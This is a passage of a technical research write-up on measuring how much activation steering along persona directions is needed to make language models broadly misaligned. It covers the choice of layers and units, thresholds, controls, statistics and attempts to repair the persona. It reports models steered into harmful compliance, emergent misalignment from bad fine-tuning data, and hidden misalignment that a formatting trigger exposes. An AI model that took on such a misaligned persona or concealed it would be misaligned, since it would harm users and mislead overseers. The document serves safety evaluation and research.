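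Drake and Eberstadt reached a less clear-cut conclusion. They started with models that four harmful datasets had already misaligned, extracted a persona direction for each dataset, and compared the directions using whitened cosines. The highest cosine was 0.27, between insecure code and bad medical advice, and the other five ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. So the four personas have something in common, but they are much less alike than personas from repeated runs on the same data.

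Whitening makes a large difference to these numbers. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and two unrelated vectors can look similar just because both have large components along the high-variance directions. Whitening rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the whitened cosine of vectors u and v is

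uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u × vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.90. If activations vary ten times as much along the first coordinate as along the other two, dividing that coordinate by ten evens out the variation. The vectors become (0.3, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0, 1), and their cosine falls to 0.08. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar drop in the cosine between the financial and sports personas, from 0.57 to 0.04. The persona directions of the base model and its instruction-tuned version kept more of their similarity, with the cosine falling from 0.80 to 0.31.

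Steering adds the raw vector, so the raw cosine describes the change made to the model's activations. The whitened cosine is better for judging whether two personas share anything distinctive. Neither cosine shows whether two directions have the same effect in the model, because testing that requires an intervention. When Drake and Eberstadt removed a medical model's own persona direction from its activations, its misalignment rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing the insecure-code persona direction instead did not get rid of the misalignment.

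Nadaf's 0.513 and Drake and Eberstadt's 0.27 are not on the same scale. Nadaf did not use whitening and averaged squared cosines, so 0.513 corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.72. Nadaf's subspaces also came from one untouched model, whereas Drake and Eberstadt's directions came from separately trained models. A model could easily represent a reckless writer in a common way across datasets, even if training on each dataset moves it in a somewhat different direction.

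Other work suggests that datasets of bad advice have much in common. Haseeb and Tahir ranked attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) by how far each one shifted the model towards its misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three fine-tunes. Restoring the original model's output for the top five heads reduced the finance model's misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5%.

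The direction also depends on the format of the data. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.80 between the directions for bad medical advice and for unpopular aesthetic preferences, but only 0.46 between those for bad medical advice and for the same advice rewritten as code. In Olmo, they found near-zero similarity between medical advice and insecure code, whereas these were the closest pair in Drake and Eberstadt's comparison. The two studies used different models and different measures, either of which could explain the conflict.

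Overall, the evidence favours several partly related directions over a single one.

### Which directions to report

For a forecast, the main direction should come from the unmodified model. The evil persona vector is the default because it takes little compute and is well tested, and contrastive teacher forcing can replace it when a model refuses to act evil. Reporting both is better because they have different weaknesses: the first depends on how the model behaves when told to be evil, and the second on how it processes text attributed to a reckless writer. If both give a low dose, the result is less likely to be an artifact of the extraction method.

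Personas differ between datasets, so it also makes sense to extract a separate direction for each relevant harmful persona, such as a reckless doctor or a careless programmer. The evaluator should report the steering strength needed for every direction, including the high values.

Steering along other directions serves as a control, to distinguish a generally brittle model from one with a second character. Suitable controls include a random vector of the same length, the Assistant Axis and a few vectors for harmless traits. The harmless traits could come from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which describes ten vectors made with Chen and colleagues' method, two for each of the "Big Five" personality traits.

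Directions from misaligned fine-tunes, and features chosen using them, belong in a separate part of the results because they already use the outcome. They are still useful for checking the other directions. If a model has a high dose along its persona vector but a low one along the direction from its own misaligned copy, the evaluator's prompts probably missed the direction the training took. Raw and whitened cosines would measure how far apart the two directions are.

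## Running the sweep and setting the threshold

For a given direction, the onset dose depends on the choice of layers, units, prompts and counting rules, and some of these choices can shift it considerably. The evaluator should make all of these choices before looking at any results.

### Layer and token positions

Researchers steer at different depths. Wang and colleagues added their features at GPT-4o's middle layer, and Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15. Nadaf steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at layers 18, 24 and 30 together, using only the leading persona direction at each. Later layers add to the residual stream, so much of a vector added at layer 18 is probably still there at layer 24. Steering at all three layers with a strength of 0.2 is therefore a stronger intervention than steering at one layer with the same strength.

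The choice of layers can decide whether steering appears to work at all. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, with the difference between its activations and those of a copy fine-tuned on insecure code. They gave it 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a set of prompts that a safe model should refuse, and counted answers that were both harmful and coherent. At the same steering coefficient, the results were:

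| Layers steered | Number of layers | Harmful and coherent answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19–23 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 21–24 | 4 | 14.4% |
| 22–25 | 4 | 33.6% |
| 24–25 | 2 | 0.3% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering in later layers doesn't cause misalignment, but they steered only two layers in the last test, so the total steering was probably weaker too. Their main experiment also used layers 22–25 and the same coefficient, but the rate there was 23.3% instead of 33.6%. That gap is larger than sampling noise would usually produce, so some other setting may have differed.

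Steering at a single layer at a fixed relative depth, such as the middle, is easiest to reproduce. An evaluator who tries several layers and keeps the smallest onset dose should try the same number of layers in every model, because the minimum of many noisy measurements tends to be lower than the minimum of a few.

The choice of which tokens to steer also matters. Nadaf steered every token, as did Wang and colleagues. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues steered the whole prompt but only the first three steps of the answer. The effect can persist because the rest of the answer still draws on the steered tokens, but this is a much lighter intervention than steering every token of a 300-token answer.

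### The unit

In symbols,

dose = α‖v‖ / N

where N is the typical activation norm at the steered layer. Some invented numbers show how misleading the coefficient α can be on its own:

| | α | Length of v | Typical activation norm N | Dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 3 | 4 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 3 | 10 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Model B, later layer | 3 | 10 | 200 | 0.15 |

The coefficient is 3 in every row, but the largest dose is four times the smallest. Dividing by N makes sense because most current language models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. A push of length 30 therefore changes the next layer's rescaled input much more when the activation has length 50 than when it has length 200.

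Raw coefficients are common in published work. Cao and colleagues used a coefficient of 3 in the main experiments on all six of their models, so the relative push probably differed between models. For Qwen3.5-27B, they also made a vector from a copy trained for one pass over the data instead of three, and used a coefficient of 9. That push was not necessarily three times as large, because the one-pass vector may have been shorter.

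The same problem may affect a finding by Bas and Novak. Their steering vector for a vegan persona worked best at higher coefficients when they built it from more examples, which they see as a benefit of more data. But the difference between positive and negative activations also shrank as they added examples, so the vectors were probably shorter. A shorter vector needs a higher coefficient to change the activations by the same amount, which may explain part of the effect.

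The evaluator also has to define "typical". Wang and colleagues measured activations on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, while Nadaf took the median norm over tokens in a pool of neutral prompts. The median is safer because a few tokens can have extremely large norms. If 99 tokens have norm 100 and one has norm 10,000, the median is 100 but the mean is 199, so using the mean would nearly halve every dose.

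### The grid, and two different doses

Wang and colleagues first steered GPT-4o with each of their 1,000 candidate features at a strength of 0.4, in units of typical activation size. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tested each at 15 evenly spaced strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they reported the misalignment at the highest strength where no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

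This is a good way to find the features that affect misalignment most, but it selects the highest steering strength at which the model's text stays coherent, not the onset dose, which is the strength at which misalignment appears. Suppose two models both stay coherent up to 0.50, but one passes 10% misalignment at 0.10 and the other at 0.45. This procedure would select 0.50 for both, even though their onset doses are very different.

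An evaluator can get the onset dose from the same grid by starting at the lowest strength and stopping at the first one that passes the threshold. Screening at one fixed strength is riskier, because a screen at 0.4 could miss a direction that causes misalignment at 0.1 and ruins the text by 0.3.

The grid should include zero, because some models give misaligned answers without any steering. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with no safety training, and it scored 7% for misalignment, mostly because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. With a 5% threshold, that model's onset dose would be zero. A 10% threshold is above that baseline and still low enough for many models to reach before they become incoherent.

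### Sampling and judging the answers

At each dose, the evaluator samples several answers to every prompt, and a judge model rates them. The prompts, judge and scoring rules should be the same for every model. Wang and colleagues also read samples of the high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned, to confirm that most of those answers were misaligned.

The threshold depends on how unusable answers are handled. Wang and colleagues resampled refusals and answers that were garbled, off topic or satirical, so their misalignment rate is a share of valid answers. If 50 of a model's 100 answers are refusals and 5 are misaligned, the rate is 5% of all answers but 10% of valid ones, so the model reaches a 10% threshold only if refusals are excluded. Refusals are normal for an aligned model, so there is a good case for keeping them in the denominator.

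### A worked example

Nadaf's sweep on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used 83 prompts and 700 answers per dose, and compared the persona direction with a random vector of the same length. Before running the sweep, Nadaf set 0.30 as the highest dose to include in the main analysis.

| Dose | Misaligned, persona | Coherent, persona | Mean alignment score, persona | Misaligned, random | Coherent, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
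| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 94.0 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 90.9 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 79.9 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 61.5 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 38.8 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 7.0 | 1.6% | 86.9% |

The misalignment rate crosses 10% between doses of 0.20 and 0.25. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives an onset dose of

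0.20 + 0.05 × (10 − 5.6) / (19.8 − 5.6) ≈ 0.215

Interpolating the log-odds instead gives 0.222, so the interpolation method hardly matters on a grid this fine. The threshold matters more, with the onset dose rising from 0.194 at a threshold of 5% to 0.250 at 20% and 0.289 at 40%. Each dose is applied at three layers at once.

The counting rule can matter just as much. Nadaf averages the rate over prompts and leaves out answers that touch on the subjects of the harmful training data. A second analysis of the same answers averaged over individual answers and included the ones Nadaf left out. This raised the rate from 19.8% to 32.3% at a dose of 0.25, and from 45.4% to 58.3% at 0.30. With a 50% threshold, the second rule would give an onset dose of about 0.284, but under Nadaf's rule the model never reaches the threshold within the coherent range.

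### Past the coherence limit

The drop to 5.4% at a dose of 0.50 is not a recovery, because only 4.7% of the answers are still coherent and most of those are misaligned. (The 5.4% can exceed the 4.7% because the first figure is an average over prompts and the second is apparently a share of all answers.)

Cao and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they varied the strength on Qwen3.5-27B. In this sweep they steered layers 0 to 15 and used the 313 StrongREJECT requests again:

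| Coefficient | Harmful and coherent answers | Share of all 313 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 27 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 40 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0% |

A moderate steering strength produced the most misalignment. At a coefficient of 3, only 63 answers were coherent, and 40 of them were harmful. At 5, four were coherent, and some of the output was little more than repeated formatting marks. Cao and colleagues warn against interpreting the fall in misalignment at higher strengths as a return to safe behaviour.

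These figures don't give an onset dose comparable to Nadaf's. The coefficients are raw, and the prompts request harmful help, so the sweep mainly measures when the model stops refusing. A model could stop refusing without volunteering malicious advice in response to an innocent question.

The evaluator should therefore look for the onset only at doses up to the coherence limit, and should test doses close enough together to find that limit. Nadaf's grid jumps from 0.30, where 98.1% of answers are coherent, to 0.50, where almost none are, so the limit could lie anywhere in between. Wang and colleagues' grid would also have included 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45.

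### Random directions

In Nadaf's sweep, even the mean alignment score stayed at about 95 when the random vector was applied at doses up to 0.30. This is strong evidence that the effect depends on the vector's direction.

The control has two weaknesses. Nadaf drew only one random vector, so the experiment doesn't show how much the effects of random vectors vary. Vectors of equal length also don't disturb the model equally. At a strength of 0.50, 86.9% of answers were coherent when the model was steered with the random vector, but only 4.7% were when it was steered with the persona direction. A random vector may therefore disturb the model too little to be a good control, which is one reason to include the harmless traits and the Assistant Axis too.

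Using more random vectors fixes the first weakness. With 20 of them, a persona direction that was no different from a random one would have the lowest onset dose only 1 time in 21, or about 5% of the time.

Cao and colleagues used a different kind of control, a vector from a copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code. Steering with it at the same coefficient and layers as in their main experiment produced no harmful answers, and all 313 answers to StrongREJECT were coherent. But they didn't rescale the vector to match the length of the insecure-code vector. If it was much shorter, the model may have stayed safe because the steering was weak.

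### Log-probabilities as an alternative to judged answers

Judged answers give little information at low doses, because the rate stays at or near zero until the model is already close to the threshold. Nadaf also used a measure that needs no sampling during the sweep. For each question there are two written answers of similar length, one misaligned and one aligned, and the margin is

log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

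where each term adds up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens. A rise of 4 in this margin multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer over the aligned one by about 55.

Nadaf steered the model at doses of 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30 and set the threshold at a rise of 4 over the unsteered margin, averaged over 75 questions. The margin first reached this threshold at 0.15, the onset dose. Only 0.3% of sampled answers in the judged sweep were misaligned at that dose, so the margin shows the change at a lower dose than the misalignment rate does. The judge's average alignment score is also more sensitive than that rate, having fallen from 94.0 to 90.9 at the same dose.

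The margin is a poor guide to the dose at which the model will give misaligned answers. Across Nadaf's full set of 195 answer pairs, the unsteered margin averaged about −79, and steering raised it by about 63 per unit of dose. If the 75 questions in the sweep had a similar starting margin, they would reach even odds at a dose of about 1.3 (79 ÷ 63). In the judged sweep, however, 45.4% of answers were misaligned at a dose of 0.30. Nadaf had considered using even odds as the threshold, but no model in the test reached it while its text was coherent.

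This is probably because a written answer is only one of many ways to be misaligned. A steered model can give terrible advice in its own words while still assigning that particular text a very low probability. For the same reason, the formula m/g, which works for a question with two possible answers, can't convert the margin on long written answers into an onset dose.

Nadaf took both answers in each pair from models that harmful fine-tuning had already misaligned, so this version of the margin isn't independent of the outcome being forecast. An evaluator could avoid that by having people or an unrelated model write the answers. The judged rate should still define the onset dose, but the margin would then be a useful addition, especially for models where that rate stays near zero throughout the sweep.

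### When the text breaks down first

Some models will become incoherent before they reach the misalignment threshold. In another planned measurement, Nadaf found that steering destroyed coherence at a dose of about 0.1, before broad misalignment appeared.

Such a model has no measured onset dose, but the sweep still gives a lower bound. If the text was coherent up to 0.30 and the rate never passed 10%, the evaluator should record the onset dose as "above 0.30". Statisticians call this a censored value. Medical trials also produce censored values when they end while some patients are still alive, and the methods researchers use for survival data work here too.

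Leaving out censored models would remove many of the models that are hardest to steer into misalignment. Recording the censored models' onset dose as exactly 0.30 would make them look easier to misalign than they are. A model recorded as "above 0.30" can't be ranked against one with an onset dose of 0.45, because its own onset dose could be higher or lower.

Censoring can happen at the low end too. If the rate is below 10% at zero dose and above 10% at the lowest positive dose tested, the onset lies between those two doses.

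### Prompts as the unit of statistics

Answers to the same prompt are not independent. Some questions bring out misalignment easily and others almost never do, so an evaluator learns much less from ten answers to one question than from one answer to each of ten questions. In one of Nadaf's other experiments, 5,200 judged answers came from only eight questions.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. With n answers in total, k answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, the effective number of independent answers is

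n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If there are 44 prompts with ten answers each and ρ is 0.5, the 440 answers give only as much precision as 80 independent ones. At a measured misalignment rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is then about 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if all 440 answers were independent.

The evaluator can bootstrap an interval for the onset dose by drawing a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and keeping all the answers to each drawn prompt at every dose. The evaluator then recalculates the curve, reads off the onset dose and repeats the process, say, 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of these onset doses. If more than 2.5% of the redrawn curves never reach the threshold within the coherent range, the interval has no upper end, and the evaluator should report something like "0.19 to above 0.30".

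These intervals can be wide. Nadaf applied this method to the slope of the misalignment rate up to a dose of 0.30. The estimate was 2.21, or a rise of about 22 percentage points for each 0.1 of dose, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 3.98. That interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. A new steering vector or a different judge would add to it.

### What a sweep costs

With the 15 strengths and 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used, and assuming ten answers per prompt, one direction requires

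15 × 44 × 10 = 6,600 answers

At 300 tokens per answer, the model generates about two million tokens. Rating alignment and coherence separately takes 13,200 calls to the judge. A baseline at zero dose adds 440 answers, which all directions can share. Nadaf's sweep was about the same size, with 7,000 answers for the persona direction and 7,000 for the random one.

Controls can easily require more answers than the main measurement. Running 20 random vectors through the full grid would take 132,000 answers. Testing them only at the persona direction's onset dose would take 8,800 and still show whether any of them has crossed the threshold by that dose.

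Using more prompts with fewer answers each would give more information from the same number of answers. With 440 answers per dose and a ρ of 0.5, 88 prompts with five answers each are equivalent to about 147 independent answers, compared with 80 for 44 prompts with ten answers each.

An evaluator can also search for the onset dose by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about four strengths (1,760 answers) instead of 15. The search has to treat incoherent text as a sign that the dose is too high, because the misalignment rate is low beyond the coherence limit and would otherwise lead the search to higher doses. But four points don't show much of the curve's shape, which the evaluator needs to tell a model with a large gap and high sensitivity from one with a small gap and low sensitivity.

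## Comparing doses between features, models, prompts and repairs

An onset dose of 0.22 is useful only when an evaluator compares it with another dose, which might come from a different feature, model or prompt, or from the same model after a repair. Each of these comparisons can go wrong in its own ways.

### Features within one model

Comparing two features is safest because both doses come from the same model. If the layer, unit, prompts and judge also match, the feature with the lower onset dose needs a smaller shift in the activations to produce the behaviour.

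OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up to Wang and colleagues' study, found that subtracting a feature often fails to misalign a normal model, even when adding that feature brings a misaligned model back to normal. If doses worked like distances, subtracting the feature should misalign the normal model, because a distance is the same in both directions.

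Wang and colleagues studied the features whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The follow-up steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activation fell most, at 0.4 times the median activation norm. Adding some of these features to misaligned models restored normal answers. Seven of the ten most effective features relate to answering questions or giving advice. The most effective, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, brought the misalignment and incoherence scores below 1% in every misaligned model. It is also the feature most active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply.

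Subtracting the same features from the original GPT-4o was much less effective. Many of the features that were best at realigning models had only a limited ability to misalign GPT-4o, whereas the misaligned persona features could do both. OpenAI concludes that the persona features drive misalignment while the assistant features protect against it.

Different starting points could explain part of the asymmetry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding a feature cuts a misaligned model's misalignment rate from 50% to 1%, a shift of 4.6 in log-odds. If subtracting the feature from the original model causes an equal shift in the opposite direction, it would raise a true rate of 1% to 50%, but a true rate of 0.01% to only about 1%. The persona features did misalign the original model at the same strength, so under this explanation they would have a higher sensitivity.

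Another explanation is that a model steered out of its assistant character can take on a poetic character as easily as a misaligned one. GPT-5 described the answers produced by subtracting the assistant persona feature as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", which resembles the mystical style Lu and colleagues got by steering far from the assistant.

The selection of features probably exaggerates the contrast between the two groups. OpenAI picked the assistant features for their ability to realign models, while Wang and colleagues had picked the persona features partly for their ability to misalign the original model. That doesn't explain why the persona features also realign models when steered in the opposite direction. The follow-up used a single strength, so it doesn't show the dose at which each effect begins, and an assistant feature might have a larger effect at another strength.

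An evaluator can rank features by onset dose if they all steer the same model towards the same behaviour. The dose that realigns a misaligned model is a separate measurement and doesn't show how far the original model was from misalignment.

### Different models

A steering vector from one model usually doesn't work in another. Qwen2.5-14B represents each token with 5,120 numbers and Gemma-3-27B with 5,376, so a vector from one can't be added to the other's activations. When two separately trained models have vectors of the same length, the 17th number in one still has no connection with the 17th number in the other. To compare doses between models, an evaluator therefore has to extract a new direction in each one, using the same recipe, and divide each dose by that model's own activation norm.

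Published steering strengths rarely allow this comparison. Cao and colleagues found that the severity of steered misalignment varied substantially with model size, but they used raw coefficients, so it is unclear how much of that variation came from steering some models harder than others in relative terms.

Some models are harder to steer than others, even when the dose is measured in the right units. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks, estimated each model's preferences from its choices, and found a direction in the activations that predicts those preferences. The predictions were slightly better in Qwen-3.5-122B (a correlation of 0.946 with the preferences) than in Gemma-3-27B (0.874). But reversing the steering changed how often Gemma chose a given task by 94 percentage points, compared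 with 6 points for Qwen. Raising the strength up to 40-fold never moved Qwen by more than 17 points.

The Qwen test was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering at a single layer may work less well in such models. If this is also true of persona directions, an evaluator might record an onset dose of "above 0.30" for such a model and wrongly call it robust.

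Drake and Eberstadt found a similar problem in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. A classifier using the model's activations ranked a misaligned answer above an aligned one about 89% of the time, so the model represents the difference. Yet steering along the persona direction mostly made its text incoherent. Drake and Eberstadt call this a representation–expression gap. The base model would have no measurable onset dose, possibly because it can't hold any character steadily enough to answer questions. Further training could give it that ability.

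One experiment transplanted the persona direction into a related model that shares only its pretraining with the source, to show that the direction itself could cause misalignment. The misalignment rate averaged 2.83% across directions from three training runs, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a larger test, the persona direction produced a rate of 3.55%, compared with 0.38% for a sentiment direction scaled to the same length. The effect appeared on all eight test questions.

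The transplant is good evidence that the direction carries something specific to misalignment, but the dose used wouldn't qualify as an onset dose. In the larger test, 3.55% of all answers and 4.92% of coherent answers were misaligned, both well below a 10% misalignment threshold. These rates imply that about 28% of the answers were incoherent, and the same calculation gives 36% for a second transplant. Both figures are well over the usual 10% limit on incoherence. Under the rules used for other models, the recipient's onset dose would also be censored.

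One way to allow for general steerability is to measure the onset doses of harmless traits in the same model and divide by their median. Here is an invented example:

| | Persona onset dose | Median dose for harmless traits | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Model Y | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Model X has the lower persona dose, but it is easy to steer towards other characters too. Model Y needs a higher dose for everything else than for the misaligned persona, which is arguably more worrying. The ratio only partly corrects for this, because a trait such as formality could lie closer to the assistant in one model than in another. It also doesn't help with a model that becomes incoherent when steered in any direction.

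Comparing doses between models is most reliable when the models share their pretraining, as two successive chat versions built on one base model do. An evaluator can then test both models with the same vector, and also test each with its own. If the newer model requires a higher dose of the older model's vector than the older model did, but the dose for each model's own vector is the same, the direction has probably rotated and the persona is no further away.

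### Different prompts

A dose is also specific to the evaluator's prompt. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B with their preference direction under two conditions. In one, a prompt told the model to play a cruel character who enjoys other people's suffering. In the other, the model had no persona prompt and answered as its default assistant. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the average activation norm.

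Without steering, the model complied with none of the harmful requests, even with the evil prompt. At a strength of 0.03, it complied with 95% of them under the evil prompt and 45% as the default assistant. If the threshold were 50% compliance, the onset dose would be below 0.03 under the evil prompt and above 0.03 for the default assistant.

Gilg and colleagues derived this direction from the default assistant's choices between tasks. It is not a persona direction, and it seems to strengthen whichever character is active. On questions about the model itself, where there was nothing to refuse, a judge's rating of how evil the answers were rose from 3.14 to 4.9 under the evil prompt. The default assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every strength tested. So the 45% compliance came from an assistant that was more willing to help with harmful requests but sounded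 no more malicious.

The experiment shows that the same steering strength can have very different effects within one model, though it doesn't give an onset dose for the misaligned persona. The effect of steering along a persona direction probably depends on the prompt as well, since Bigelow and colleagues found that prompts and steering add together in the log-odds. If so, a single dose per model would apply only to the prompt the evaluator chose.

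Even formatting can change the misalignment rate. Drake and Eberstadt tested a model fine-tuned on insecure code and found a rate of 4.8% in the plain-text format used for training and 2.1% in the model's usual chat format. If an evaluator used plain text for a base model and the chat format for its instruction-tuned version, the formats alone could produce a difference in dose.

Running the sweep under a second prompt also helps separate the gap from the sensitivity. The two invented models from earlier both have an onset dose of 2, although model A has twice the gap and twice the sensitivity of model B. A prompt that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards the misaligned answer distinguishes the models, because it lowers model A's onset dose to 1.5 and model B's to 1.

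This assumes that the prompt shifts both models equally, which is doubtful. Zeng and colleagues found that the word "evil" made gpt-oss-20b refuse; another model might play along. Using identical wording does still make a comparison reproducible. An evaluator should report at least three doses: one with no persona prompt, one with a fixed harmful persona prompt, and one with questions formatted like the training data that causes concern. The first is the natural one to compare between models, because people normally use them without a persona prompt.

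### Before and after a repair

A developer who has weakened a misaligned persona needs to know whether the repair removed it or only suppressed it. Ordinary questions are a poor test, since a model can score zero on them both before and after the repair. Nadaf proposed measuring the steering dose needed to bring the persona back. If the repair removed the persona, this dose should be larger than before, and each further increase should have less effect, whereas the old dose should still work if the persona was only suppressed.

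Nadaf tried this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, starting from the original model with no harmful fine-tuning. The repair replaced a weight matrix W with

(I − UUᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix and the columns of U are 12 perpendicular directions that span the persona subspace. The change deletes the part of the matrix's output that lies in that subspace and leaves the rest alone. Nadaf applied it to the two matrices that write into the residual stream at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, then steered the edited model at those layers. The results use the log-probability margin between misaligned and aligned written answers, with the onset again set at a rise of 4:

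| Model | Direction added | Rise in margin per unit of dose | Onset dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Persona | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona, extracted again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random | 1.1 | Not reached |

The onset dose didn't change. The slope became 1.21 times as steep (95% interval 1.12 to 1.37), whereas a successful removal should have made it flatter. Nadaf also repeated the extraction on the edited model to check whether the persona had moved to a new direction. About 97% of the new direction lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

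The unchanged onset dose is weaker evidence than it looks because the grid had steps of 0.075. An onset of 0.15 means only that the margin passed the threshold somewhere between 0.075 and 0.15, so an increase from 0.08 to 0.14 would not have shown up. The slope is more informative because it uses every dose on the grid.

The threshold also misses repairs that only widen the gap. Nadaf measured the rise of 4 from each model's own margin at zero dose. In the linear model, the margin rises by the sensitivity times the dose, so the onset dose depends only on the sensitivity. A repair that doubled the gap without changing the sensitivity would make the model much safer but leave the onset dose unchanged. An absolute threshold on the judged misalignment rate would detect a change in the gap, but this experiment sampled no answers to judge.

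The edit stops six matrices from writing into the persona subspace, but steering writes there directly, and the edit leaves the later layers' response to that subspace largely unchanged. So this kind of edit could hardly raise the onset dose much, however well it worked in normal use.

The repeated extraction is better evidence that the repair failed, because it measures the edited model without steering it. When the model read the same text attributed to a misaligned assistant and to an aligned one, its activations still differed in nearly the same direction as before the edit. That makes sense, since the edit changed only 6 of the 96 such matrices in the model's 48 layers.

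To repair models that harmful fine-tuning had misaligned, Nadaf also tried deleting the persona component from their weight changes. This component made up about 0.3% of the total change, and deleting it did not selectively reduce the preference for misaligned answers. Removing the persona directions from the activations during generation worked better, eliminating 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%).

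Adding a direction can have a much stronger effect than removing it. The preference direction in Gemma is an extreme case. Steering along it almost completely controlled which task the model chose, but when Gilg and colleagues removed it, the choice stayed the same in 98–99% of pairs. The model apparently has other ways of making the same choice. So even when a low dose along a direction is enough to change a model's behavior, deleting that direction may not repair the model.

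Steering against the persona direction during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-7B away from the persona throughout fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and the final misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. Steering in random directions left the rate at or below its level without steering. They propose that training compensated for the steering by strengthening the persona, and that nothing counteracted this once the steering stopped.

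A repaired model also needs testing under prompts that might bring the persona back. Nadaf gave the edited model, without steering, a trigger prompt whose framing makes bad behaviour unsurprising, and the margin moved towards the misaligned answers. The paper's main text puts the margin above the onset threshold, but the appendix and its results table put it below. Either way, the prompt partly substituted for steering. Dubiński and colleagues' models give a stronger reason to include such prompts, because a formatting instruction exposed their hidden misalignment.

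A comparison of doses before and after a repair is valid when the evaluator keeps the vector, the prompts and the judge fixed, and expresses both doses relative to the original model's activation norm. If each model's own norm were used, a repair that only made the activations larger would change the reported dose. The evaluator should also test a vector newly extracted from the repaired model, since the old one may no longer be the direction that needs the smallest dose. If both vectors need a larger dose than before to reach the same judged misalignment rate, with or without a trigger prompt, the repair has probably worked to some degree.

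### A brittle model or a second character

The rest of the dose curve helps show whether a low onset dose comes from general brittleness or from a second, malicious character. Misalignment that appears only just before the text becomes incoherent may be part of that breakdown. A second character is the better explanation if the model stays fluent and its answers grow steadily more malicious over a wide range of doses.

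In Nadaf's sweep, text stayed coherent up to at least 1.4 times the onset dose, which is a fairly wide range. The one random vector had almost no effect over that range, though it should have affected a generally brittle model. For this model, the evidence therefore favours a specific persona over general brittleness.

A wide range of working doses still doesn't prove that the model already had a malicious character. Any good direction for a character trait might give fluent answers over a range of doses, and the steering could be building the character from separate parts that the model never normally combines. The judge also rates one answer at a time, so it can't detect whether the answers all come from the same character.

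A histogram of individual alignment scores at each dose would show more directly than averages whether steering switches the model between two characters or gradually wears away the assistant character. With switching, most answers should be clearly normal or clearly malicious, and a higher dose should change only the proportions, whereas with gradual wear all the answers should get worse together. Nadaf's averages don't clearly fit either pattern. At a dose of 0.25, the misalignment rate was 19.8%. Even if all the misaligned answers scored zero and the rest kept a normal score of about 94, the average would be about 75, but it was 61.5. That suggests many of the other answers had deteriorated too. Under the alternative counting rule, however, 32.3% of answers were misaligned, and the same calculation gives about 64, which is close to the real average.

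Drake and Eberstadt compared the two explanations by measuring how far fine-tuning had moved each model back towards the base version, as general erosion would, and how far it had moved the model towards the misaligned persona. All fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned model moved back towards the base to a similar extent (cosines of 0.75 to 0.80), whether the training code was secure or insecure and whether the method was LoRA or full fine-tuning. Only LoRA on insecure code, the one combination that produced broad misalignment, moved the model towards the persona. Full fine-tuning left the model almost entirely well behaved despite similar erosion.

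This is probably the best evidence that erosion alone isn't enough to cause misalignment, at least in Qwen2.5-32B. The persona direction came from the misaligned LoRA models, so those models were bound to move towards it somewhat, but that doesn't explain why equally eroded models behaved well. OpenAI's results suggest that both processes can happen together, because bad advice strengthened persona features and weakened assistant features in the same models.

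Costa and Vicente argue that fine-tuning does a different kind of damage. They had models play 100 characters and answer a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, asking each question ten times. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 73% of the time, up from 19%. Across four models, a measure of how consistently each character answered the same question fell by an average of 75%. The models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

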